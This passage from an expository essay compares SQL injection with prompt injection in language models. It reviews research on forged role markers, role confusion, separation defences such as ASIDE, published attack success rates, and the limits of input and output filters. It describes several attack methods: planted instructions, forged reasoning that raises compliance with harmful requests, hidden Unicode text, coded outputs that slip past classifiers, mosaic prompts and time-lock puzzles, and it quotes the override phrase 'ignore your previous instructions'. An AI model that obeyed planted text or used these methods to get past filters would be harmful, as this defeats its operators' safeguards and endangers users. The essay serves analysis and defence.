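A parameterised query can also fail when the query itself has no fault. *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* (Gerste, 2025) examines the messages that carry queries and values to the database. A PostgreSQL message starts with one byte for its type and four bytes for its length, followed by the content. Four bytes can't express a number above 4,294,967,295. If a library builds a message five bytes longer than that and doesn't check the size, the length wraps around like a car's odometer and the field contains 4.

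The database reads a very short message and treats the next byte, which is in the middle of the attacker's value, as the start of a new message. The attacker can therefore place a complete message there, containing any query, and the database runs it. The programmer had correctly separated the query from the value, and the database never parsed the value as part of the original query. But that separation depended on the boundary between messages, which the attack broke.

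Gerste, who works for the security company Sonar, tested thirteen PostgreSQL libraries across four groups of programming languages. Five were exploitable, four for Go and one for C#. Six more contained the error but weren't exploitable, probably in part because Java and JavaScript limit strings to less than four gigabytes. Harbor, which companies use to store and distribute packaged software, used a vulnerable library. An attacker could exploit Harbor in its default configuration without logging in.

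This attack is simple to prevent. RustSec's *Binary Protocol Misinterpretation caused by Truncating or Overflowing Casts* (2024), a notice about the same error in a Rust library called SQLx, advises applications to reject any input over four gigabytes. Many web servers already have a much lower limit. No customer has a surname that long, so the limit would not exclude any of the shop's customers. A recogniser that checked the length of each surname would have prevented the attack, even if the programmer who wrote it had never heard of the attack.

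### What the numbers count

SQL injection still causes serious damage. In 2023, attackers used it to steal data through MOVEit, a program organisations use to send each other files. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. The criminal group Cl0p claimed responsibility. MOVEit's maker, Progress Software, patched three critical flaws between 31 May and 15 June. The attacks led CISA and the FBI to issue their alert the following March.

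In a more recent case, Arista announced on 22 October 2026 that attackers were exploiting an SQL injection flaw in VeloCloud Orchestrator, its software for managing the networks of whole companies (The Hacker News, *Arista Warns of Critical VeloCloud SQL Injection Zero-Day Exploited in Attacks*, 2026). Anyone with a login, even a customer who could only view settings, could use it to take full control of the orchestrator. The flaw has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10.

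David C nevertheless writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is "now rarely seen in websites". MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) seems to contradict this, ranking SQL injection second, behind cross-site scripting, and operating-system command injection ninth. MITRE, a US non-profit, scores each type of weakness by combining the number of its CVE records, which are entries in a public catalogue of flaws, with their average severity.

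The order changes when MITRE counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) is based on 182 records that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in about a year. Operating-system command injection ranks first, with 20 cases, while SQL injection has four and isn't in the top ten. The security company Cyble counted 245 additions in calendar year 2025 and also found operating-system command injection in first place, with 18.

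MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) suggests several reasons the lists differ. Code-scanning tools find some flaws easily, which raises the number of reports of them. Attackers prefer flaws with the most useful results, such as running their own code, which command injection allows immediately. Investigators also notice some attacks more readily than others, so a flaw can be missing from the exploited list because nobody detected its use.

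A case count also doesn't measure how many people each flaw harms. The MOVEit flaw affected thousands of organisations, but it counts the same as a flaw with an equal severity score in a program with fifty users.

Neither ranking is a rate per application, which would require knowing what share of all applications is vulnerable. Suppose 1% of 100,000 applications once had an SQL injection flaw, and 0.1% of ten million have one now. The number of flawed applications would have risen from 1,000 to 10,000, even though an application is now one-tenth as likely to have the flaw. A rank is even less informative than a count, since SQL injection can move up simply because another weakness moves down.

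The counts also depend on how hard people look and how they label what they find. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection records than the year before, but most other weaknesses rose as well. The organisation that published the flaw also named its type in 67% of records, up from 53%. In early 2023, the technology news site The Stack analysed 90,000 records and found a sharp five-year rise in reported SQL injection. It noted that both researchers and criminals often find such flaws with free tools. AI has since added to the search, and *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) describes an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports".

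David C may therefore be right about websites. CVE records mostly cover products that many customers install, and a flaw in a company's own website usually gets no record. Websites could have become much safer while researchers kept finding SQL injection in file-transfer programs, network managers and small add-ons. But David C gives no figure, and the rankings can't supply one. Settling the matter would take a survey that tested a random sample of applications the same way every year.

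### Why the fix took so long

The dates suggest that a good defence does not spread by itself. MySQL gained prepared statements, the feature behind parameterised queries, in 2004. By David C's dating, SQL injection peaked about six years later. The MOVEit attacks came 19 years after the MySQL release, and the Arista attacks 22 years after.

Unsafe defaults are part of the reason. Joining strings is among the first things a programmer learns, and a concatenated query works in tests that use ordinary names. Only someone who already knows about the danger has a reason to write the parameterised version. CISA and the FBI attribute the flaws to developers' "inattention". A description quoted in ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it's time to delete SQL injection flaws* attributes them to the language itself, in which commands and data share the same text. The agencies' remedy fits the second explanation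 better. They want software companies to give programmers libraries that are safe by default and to check every proposed code change for unsafe queries. Both measures protect a programmer who isn't paying attention, and David C credits better defaults with much of the improvement in websites.

Better defaults do little for old code. When MySQL added prepared statements, every existing program kept running with its concatenated queries. Someone has to find and rewrite each of those queries, and missing one can expose the whole database. Flaws in libraries can also survive for years. According to RustSec's notice about SQLx, the faulty code had been there essentially since the beginning, and RustSec assumes that every version before the fix was vulnerable. After a library is fixed, developers still have to update each application that uses it. Of the five libraries that Gerste found exploitable,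 two had a fixed version, and three had none a year after Gerste reported the problem.

Incentives matter too, because the company that writes a flawed program suffers only part of the harm. In the MOVEit attacks, much of the harm fell on Progress Software's customers and on people who had never heard of the company. CISA and the FBI make this argument in their alert. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a review in which CISA returned to it. In CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, 41.5% of entries belong to types that have been on MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames organisational culture rather than technical difficulty. But the percentage covers many weaknesses besides injection and doesn't establish the cause. Old code and unsafe defaults would keep the same types on the list even if companies had an excellent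 culture.

Disagreement between parsers is a much smaller cause, but it affects people who did use the recommended defence. Better training or stronger incentives wouldn't have helped a Go programmer who wrote a correct parameterised query on top of a faulty library. These failures need unusual conditions, such as a batch file, psql or a four-gigabyte input. RyotaK described the batch-file flaw, BatBadBut, as "bad, but not the worst". Library maintainers can also fix these failures centrally.

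Parameterised queries worked, where programmers used them, because nobody had to recognise an attack. The database receives the query and the value separately. Whether a language model can have anything similar is another question. Programmers could also finish applying the defence, because they could list every query in their code and rewrite the ones that used concatenation, whereas they could never list everything an attacker might type.

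## Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

Part of the defence against SQL injection also works for language models, because developers can protect the markers in the token sequence that show whose text comes next. Nobody has found an equivalent defence for the sentences between the markers.

### Forged role markers

Chat software gives each stretch of text a role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the user's messages, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for the results of tool calls. A chat template joins these into one text, with a marker at the start of each part. Developers train models to give the system role the most authority and to treat tool results as information only.

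If the furniture shop's software pastes each incoming email into the template unchanged, a customer could include the marker that opens the system role, followed by a new refund policy, and the model might treat that policy as the shop's own. SQL injection with an apostrophe works the same way, because the attacker's text closes the section reserved for it and what follows can be treated as having more authority.

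Escaping prevents this forgery only if it covers the characters that the chat format uses, as Rashidi showed in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026). Handlebars is a widely used tool for filling in templates, and the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications. Unless a programmer turns escaping off, Handlebars escapes the characters with a special meaning in HTML, which include angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or hash signs.

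Rashidi compared six styles of role marker. Escaping destroyed every marker in the three styles built from angle brackets, including Meta's Llama 3 style, and four of the six markers in another style. It had no effect on the two styles that use a word with a colon or a heading with hash signs.

Rashidi then sent the completed templates to four models, with planted text that told the model to drop its task and print a code word. With Llama 3's markers, escaping cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o mini from 56% to 12%. With the colon markers, the attack succeeded in every trial, with or without escaping. The markers reached the models as ordinary text in these trials. Rashidi expects escaping to make a larger difference in systems that convert such text into control tokens.

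The remedy is to encode untrusted text for the format it will be inserted into. Many chat formats reserve special tokens for their markers. A developer can configure the tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, to produce those tokens only for the template's own markers. A copy of a marker in an email then becomes ordinary tokens, so the email can't start a new turn, just as a value in a parameterised query can't add a condition.

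But Rashidi also tested a bare instruction, with no role markers in the attack or the template. It succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack in the study. All four models are small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The defence also has a more general limitation, because an attack written in ordinary sentences contains nothing for correct encoding to remove.

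### Sentences that no grammar can sort

The sentence "Refund order 4417" is a command when it appears in the shop's standing instructions. In a customer's email it is a request, which the agent should weigh against the shop's policy. If the customer is quoting what a member of staff wrote last week, it is evidence. The string is the same in all three cases, so no recogniser can classify it from the string alone.

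The shop's software can track where each sentence came from, so it could label the whole email as data, as a parameterised query does with a surname. But a database can use a surname without understanding it, because it only compares characters, and the surname never affects which operation the database performs. The agent has to work out from the email that the lamp is broken and the customer wants a refund, and then choose a tool accordingly. The shop wants the email to influence the agent's actions, but only in some ways, and it can't list those ways in a grammar.

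David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection because a SQL database distinguishes instructions from data and processes them differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions, or highlighting the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

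David C suggests treating the model instead as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on. A language model is "inherently confusable", in David C's phrase, because that check would depend on the same unreliable reading of the text. Developers should therefore reduce the likelihood and the damage of an attack, mostly with safeguards outside the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use of a language model.

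This is sound advice, but predicting the next token doesn't in itself rule out a reliable distinction between instructions and data. Models trained to predict tokens have learned to translate and to write programs without anyone building in a translator or a compiler. They might also learn to treat a sentence according to its source. David C writes only that the problem may never be totally mitigated. *Foundations of Language Model Security*, the description of a 2026 NeurIPS workshop, treats it as an open question whether such weaknesses are inherent in current architectures or result from particular design choices.

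### A proof of inseparability

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), Pant, Lohani and Kumar conclude from a mathematical argument that no defence inside an ordinary language model can guarantee perfect protection against prompt injection.

Their security property, Semantic-Faithful Control, concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. Let s be the trusted instructions, let u and u′ be two untrusted messages, and let C be the probabilities of the model's possible decisions. The property requires that:

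if u and u′ have the same meaning, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′).

For example, suppose two customers send the same complaint about a broken lamp, but one complaint ends with a meaningless string of characters. The agent must be equally likely to refund each customer.

This property differs from resistance to prompt injection. It lets the meaning of an email affect the agent's decisions, so an agent that obeyed every planted order, however the attacker phrased it, would still satisfy the property. It rules out only attacks that change a decision by changing the form of a message. The mismatch exists partly because the field, according to the NeurIPS workshop, has no shared formal definition of security for language models.

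The proof starts from the way a model represents text. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and then transforms those numbers through many layers of calculation. The word "refund" has the same embedding whether the shop or a stranger wrote it. Pant and colleagues ask how well anyone could guess the source of a piece of text from its internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

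P = ½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce every representation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. Suppose a model has only three possible internal states:

| Internal state | Share of trusted text | Share of untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 60% |

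TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, or ½(0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6. P is then ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.2, which is the error rate of the best strategy: guessing "trusted" for A, "untrusted" for C and either for B.

A model combines information from different positions in the text through an operation called attention. When the shop's agent decides whether to call the refund tool, its calculation includes numbers that come from the email. The agent needs those numbers to respond to what the customer wrote, so untrusted text can always influence the decision.

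Paraphrase, translation, odd formatting and meaningless additions can produce endlessly many versions of a message with the same meaning. Training covers only a finite number of them, and correct behaviour on those doesn't establish correct behaviour on the rest. The architecture has no other mechanism to enforce correct behaviour. Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect Semantic-Faithful Control is impossible inside the model.

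### What the proof assumes

The error formula matters only if trusted and untrusted representations overlap. Raw embeddings do overlap. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages, depending on the tokeniser. But besides the token itself, a model can use its position and everything that came before to identify its source, and the earlier text may include a marker that outsiders can't forge.

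The paper assumes the overlap for the later representations, which do combine this information. It states that its main result doesn't need the assumption, but the proofs of both the error result and the main theorem use it. The supporting measurement, from Llama 3.1 8B, uses maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart. Its value for system prompts and user messages was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer. This shows that the distributions differ but can't establish that they overlap, because two distributions can be close on this scale without sharing a single point.

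Some evidence weighs against a large overlap in ordinary use. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens by their internal representations. In standard models, the classifiers became reliable after several layers, even on deliberately difficult prompts. However, those prompts weren't attacks. An attacker can search for text whose representation resembles that of a trusted instruction, and a large overlap is much more plausible for such text.

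The final step of the proof also goes too far. Training cannot guarantee the right decision on an untested message, but the proof concludes that the model makes the wrong one. A model might handle every untested message correctly even if no one could certify that it would. For example, an agent that refused every refund would satisfy the property, even though it had read the emails. The argument supports only the conclusion that correct answers on a finite set of examples can't certify a model's behaviour on everything else. This is true of testing any program, though for a small conventional program, such as Dullien's toy server, someone can sometimes prove from the code how it behaves on untested inputs.

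The paper's behavioural test didn't find a violation either. The researchers tried five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused the harmful request every time. The attacks changed the length and wording of the refusals, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't violate the property they were testing. A 2023 attack they cite, by Zou and colleagues, is better evidence. Adding meaningless strings to the end of harmful requests made several models comply instead of refusing.

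Even if the proof were flawless, the theorem would allow very low failure rates. If TV were 0.999998, P would be one in a million, which is still imperfect by the theorem's standard but might be good enough for a furniture shop. However, P is an average over a given distribution of text, and attackers choose their text to be confusing. Pant and colleagues also give a version of the formula in which an attacker picks the untrusted text to make TV as small as possible. They expect the error to approach random guessing as the attacker's effort grows, but they don't prove it.

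The theorem does not cover several kinds of system. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks connected only by a restricted interface. It could block attention from untrusted text to the calculations that control decisions. It could give each token a permanent source label that no user can write and no layer can alter. Or software outside the model could make the decisions about tools and memory, as the shop's payment software does when it checks a refund.

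### Role confusion inside models

Pant and colleagues assumed that trusted and untrusted text overlap inside a model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured something close to this overlap by checking which role a model's internal state associates with each piece of text, and whether that role matches the marker.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. They took neutral text from the web and wrapped each passage in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. They trained the probe to identify the role. Because the passage was the same each time, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the internal numbers.

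The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user markers. The way the text was written affected the model's internal representation of it far more than the markers did.

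The same held for user and tool, the roles that matter most to the furniture shop. Using 200 real conversations and four open models, the researchers put user-written text inside tool markers, where a planted instruction would be. The probes still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

This mismatch also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages and surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which declared that the user had written it. The attack succeeded if an agent that was supposed to summarise the page instead sent a secret file to an outsider. Over 1,000 attempts, this happened 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like user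 text.

In another attack, the researchers wrote text in the style of a model's private reasoning and placed it in the user's message. They tested six models on 313 harmful requests. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied with at most 4% of them. With it, the three GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the forgeries to remove the style while keeping the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

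Ye and colleagues infer that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. The rewriting experiment is good evidence for this, although rewriting changes many features of a text at once. The study of framings is weaker evidence, because a framing could raise both the probe's reading and the agent's compliance without the first causing the second. The researchers probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A probe trained on neutral text also can't show that the true label has disappeared from the model's internal state. A classifier trained on conflicting markers and styles might still find the label there, which would mean the model has the information but makes little use of it.

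The results still help to explain why forged reasoning makes an attack so much more effective. When the researchers planted an ordinary fake user command in a web page, most of the models followed it in 0% to 2% of attempts. Adding forged reasoning raised this to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues think that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track where text came from. If so, a low rate on familiar attacks does not reliably predict how a model will handle a new one.

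### Attempts to build the separation in

The earliest defences changed the text without changing the model. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, which marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. David C cites this work as evidence that marking makes injection harder. Marking can't make injection impossible, because the model still has to interpret the marked text and decide what to do with it.

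Also in 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks the user's text and the user's text outranks tool results. Model developers have since built on this idea, but models may not learn to distinguish the roles as intended. According to Ye and colleagues, later studies moved instructions from one role to another and often found no change in the output. Another study found that training a model on role separation could teach it to rely on position. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' own probes found that the later a token came in the sequence, the less its internal state resembled system text, and that inserting system markers made no difference.

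StruQ, short for "structured queries", borrows more directly from SQL. Chen and colleagues (2024) put instructions and data in separate channels and trained the model to follow only instructions in the first channel. Their later method, SecAlign, uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to be more likely to give the better of two responses. The better response in this case is the one that ignores the planted instruction instead of following it.

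A parameterised query and StruQ both take in instructions and data through separate channels. The database parser then always treats the value as data, whereas the model in StruQ has learned to do so from examples. Zverev and colleagues tested some baseline models that had reserved markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which, but had not been trained on examples of attacks. Attacks from StruQ's test set succeeded against these models about 45% of the time on average.

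Adding examples of attacks helps a model recognise more of them, but an attacker can then look for attacks the examples missed. Ye and colleagues cite research, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which adaptive attackers and human testers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

Zverev and colleagues tried changing the model itself, with a method called ASIDE. It leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens as they are. For data tokens, it takes the numbers in each embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "refund" therefore has one embedding in the shop's instructions and another in a customer's email. The shop's software applies the rotation based on where the text came from, so nothing a customer writes can undo it.

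The researchers trained six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions that included no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data. A model scored well if it followed the inserted instruction when it was among the instructions and ignored it when it was in the data. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with standard models, with little loss in answer quality.

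It also made indirect prompt injection less successful:

| Benchmark | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, attacks in ordinary text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, attacks in code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, first set of attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, second set of attacks | 45% | 36% |

These attack success rates are averages over the six models, and ASIDE did not help in every case. On Llama 2 7B, for example, the second set of StruQ attacks succeeded slightly more often with ASIDE than without it. An older method called ISE, which adds a learned set of numbers to each data embedding, made almost no difference on average. With ISE, classifiers could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input, but this advantage mostly disappeared in later layers, while ASIDE preserved more of it.

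Zverev and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly than Ye and colleagues did in their framing study. In an ASIDE model, they gave a planted instruction the unrotated embeddings that mark text as coming from the developer. The model carried out the instruction almost twice as often, even though the text was the same, so the internal label was responsible for part of the model's resistance to planted instructions.

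Pant and colleagues describe ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. If they are right, meeting that requirement gives little protection on its own, because more than a quarter of the attacks in both StruQ sets still succeeded. The rotation supplies a label that attackers can't forge, but the model still learns from training what to do with it. The tests used fixed attacks and single exchanges. An attacker who designed text specifically to defeat ASIDE would probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

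### Attack rates for current models

Companies now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Much of the testing comes from Gray Swan, a security company that is separate from the model developers but works closely with them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. They include employees of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as staff of the British and American government AI institutes.

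The earliest figures here for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat also covered Opus 4.8, and Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reported the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. The OpenAI figure, from August, comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

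| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | Rate per single attempt | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
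| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Share of all attempts | 3.77% |

Newer models resist injection better, at least where the test stayed the same. On the indirect injection benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 is less than half the rate against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model on that benchmark, which implies a rate below 2.0%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of a newer model on 9 November, so these rates don't describe the company's latest model.

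Comparisons between tests are much less reliable. The safeguards in the table are extra protections around the model, and they cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 on the coding test from 7.03% to 2.09%. Digital Applied compares Fable 5's 0.41% with the 2.09% figure, so the 0.41% probably includes safeguards too and doesn't measure the model alone. Results also depend on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

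You also can't calculate a persistent attacker's success rate from the rate per attempt. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Gray Swan measured 63%. Apparently some cases resist almost every attempt, while others fail quickly. The furniture shop can't learn from an average which kind its refund agent is.

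According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, a true success rate for attacks of up to about 2.3% would be statistically compatible with that result. They are unlikely to be a random sample of what future attackers will try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

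OpenAI's figures also differ sharply by channel. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful ones. The failure rate for indirect attacks was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The two sets of attacks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of the channels. But text from tools should have the least authority under the instruction hierarchy, and it makes up most of what a support agent reads.

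## What filters on text can and cannot catch

An agent that follows even a few percent of the planted instructions it reads is a risk, so developers also put filters around the model. An input filter can stop an attack before it reaches the model. An output filter examines only what the model produces, so it can also catch a misaligned model that nobody attacked.

Companies use similar filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Much of the best evidence about filters comes from jailbreaks. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who wants the model's answer, whereas someone who plants an instruction in an email usually wants the agent to do something.

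### Blocklists, classifiers and judges

A blocklist is a list of forbidden strings or patterns. The furniture shop might reject any email that contains "ignore your previous instructions". The check is fast and anyone can see why it blocked a message, but an attacker can reword the order to get past it, as attackers do with SQL injection. A broader pattern would also reject the customer who writes "please ignore my previous email". Blocklists work better on outputs with a fixed format. A payment card number has a known range of lengths and a check digit, so a program can find one in a reply with few mistakes if the agent writes it in the usual way.

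Developers build a classifier by training a model on messages labelled harmful or harmless. The model scores each new message, and the filter blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. A classifier can recognise wordings that nobody listed, to the extent that they resemble its training examples.

A model-based judge is a general language model that receives a written policy with each message and checks whether the message breaks it. The shop can change the policy by editing a paragraph, and the judge can consider context, such as whose address appears in a reply. But having a second model read everything adds expense and delay, and an attacker can also write text aimed at the judge. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that safety classifiers are themselves machine learning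 models and have the same weaknesses as other such models.

The last two kinds overlap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic began with judges that worked from a prompt, then trained language models for the job. The trained versions can be much cheaper to run, and Anthropic can correct them systematically when testers find a weakness.

### When the filter and the model read different text

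In the null-character attack, the certificate authority approved one name and the browser read another. A filter in front of a language model can fail in the same way, because it protects the model only if it interprets the message as the model will.

Hidden Unicode text is a simple example. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, and some of those characters are invisible. One group of them duplicates the ordinary keyboard characters, so a message can contain whole sentences that a screen doesn't display. The tokeniser still turns this hidden text into tokens, and some models can read it. An employee reviewing the email sees only a complaint about a lamp, and a blocklist that looks for ordinary letters misses the hidden ones because they have different numbers.

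The shop can fix this by deleting such characters first and giving the same cleaned text to the reviewer, the filter and the model. But some invisible characters have legitimate uses. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales use invisible copies of keyboard characters, and Persian and several Indian languages use other invisible characters to control how letters join. A furniture shop can do without the flags, but a translation service would damage its customers' text if it deleted every invisible character.

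Cleaning up characters doesn't remove the larger differences between what a filter and a model can read. A model may be able to read dozens of languages, bad spelling, riddles and many kinds of code, and any of these can get past a filter that can't read them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an August 2026 case in which the assistant Grok leaked users' personal data. Researchers attribute the leak to guardrails that did not read a planted message the way the model did.

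An output filter can miss a harmful answer if it doesn't see the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original design had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and the output classifier never received the question. Testers got models to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. The question set up this code, so the answer looked innocent on its own.

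Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. A later version adds a probe, like those Ye and colleagues used, that takes the guarded model's internal activations as input. The probe can misinterpret those activations, but it works from the model's own representation of the text, which removes one source of disagreement between the filter and the model.

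### Judging text by its meaning

Even if the filter and the model read the same text, the filter still has to decide whether the text is harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do this reliably if the rule concerns meaning, such as "gives no instructions for illegal acts", rather than form, such as "contains no word from this list".

Language models can write code, so a filter on their output may need to recognize malicious programs. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide in every case whether another program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. Blocking all malicious code while allowing all other code is therefore an undecidable problem.

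The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They point out that virus detection is hard anyway, but virus scanners are still useful, and a filter can also block whatever it can't prove harmless.

Glukhov and colleagues' next argument applies to outputs of limited length. Suppose a user can teach a model any reversible code, and the filter cannot determine which code is in use. The reply "Your lamp will arrive on Thursday" might be literal, or "Thursday" might stand for a digit of someone else's card number. They require the filter to treat a coded message the same way as the plain one. Any permitted message could stand for a forbidden one under some code, so a filter that follows this rule must block every message or none.

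The proof assumes that the model can apply any code it learns, but Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes at this unless they have a tool such as a code interpreter. The proof also makes a more demanding assumption, that the filter must block any message that *could* be coded. A shop doesn't need a filter that strict, because it can accept that "Thursday" nearly always means Thursday. The user also has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads both sides of the conversation may catch the explanation. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. The argument still rules out a guarantee based on the output alone, and it applies more strongly to a misaligned model that already shares a code with the recipient, because nobody has to explain the code.

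Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts," in which a user combines harmless pieces into a forbidden output. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, needs one function to find files and another to encrypt them, and so does an ordinary backup program. A user could request each function in a separate conversation, and a filter would have no reason to block either request. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem, and it applies even to a perfect filter that judges one conversation at a time.

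The user has to know how the pieces fit together, so this method helps a competent programmer more than a beginner. A company can look for suspicious combinations in a user's history, but the user can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

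### Filters with less computing power than the model

Filters have to check so many messages that companies want them to use much less compute than the model they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle to prove that this gap in compute can make a filter fail.

A sender can make such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to open it, and using more computers doesn't help. In the best-known version, the sender picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a number r. The solution is

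r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known way to find it is to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. The sender knows the primes and can shrink the exponent first:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and the solution is r^e mod n.

For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. An outsider squares r ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The sender calculates that 1,024 mod 60 is 4, and that 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the trillions, the outsider's calculation takes a very long time, while the sender's is still short.

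In the proof, an attacker locks a forbidden request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, and then carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from a harmless one, even if the filter's designers know how the attack works.

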